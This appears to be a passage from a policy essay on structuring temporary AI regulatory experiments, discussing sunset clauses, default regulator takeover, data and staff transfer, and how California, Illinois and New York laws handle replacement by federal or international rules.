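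An expiry date alone is weak protection against a temporary arrangement becoming permanent. In 2001 the US Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The members of an AI experiment should therefore publish an independent review several months before they vote on whether to renew it. They could also follow California's SB 53, which provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster and requires the consortium to dissolve as soon as it delivers its report.

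Companies' behaviour also depends on what happens if nobody acts. A company that dislikes an industry body's rules can stall if they lapse in 2029, but it has a reason to help write workable rules if a regulator takes over automatically. In an international experiment, automatic takeover would need a willing regulator in each country, with the necessary powers already in law.

Contracts must cover data transfer before testing begins, because a company may later refuse to hand over embarrassing results. Staff are harder to move, because few good AI engineers will accept a civil service salary. The companies could agree to lend engineers to the regulator for a year, as nuclear companies lend theirs to INPO.

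A handover can also weaken a rule, and the state laws offer a partial solution. California may accept a federal system for reporting incidents in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The Illinois Senate's text adds that the federal system must require independent audits. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let developers meet one of its requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. Countries in an AI experiment could likewise promise in advance to replace their trial rules with any international rule that is at least as strict.

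California's and New York's AI laws have no expiry date, but officials in both states will recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Legislators don't have to act on the recommendations. New York's new AI office can add some reporting requirements, so it could fill a gap without another law. Congress could still override these laws, as the White House has urged it to do, even if the federal replacement were weaker.
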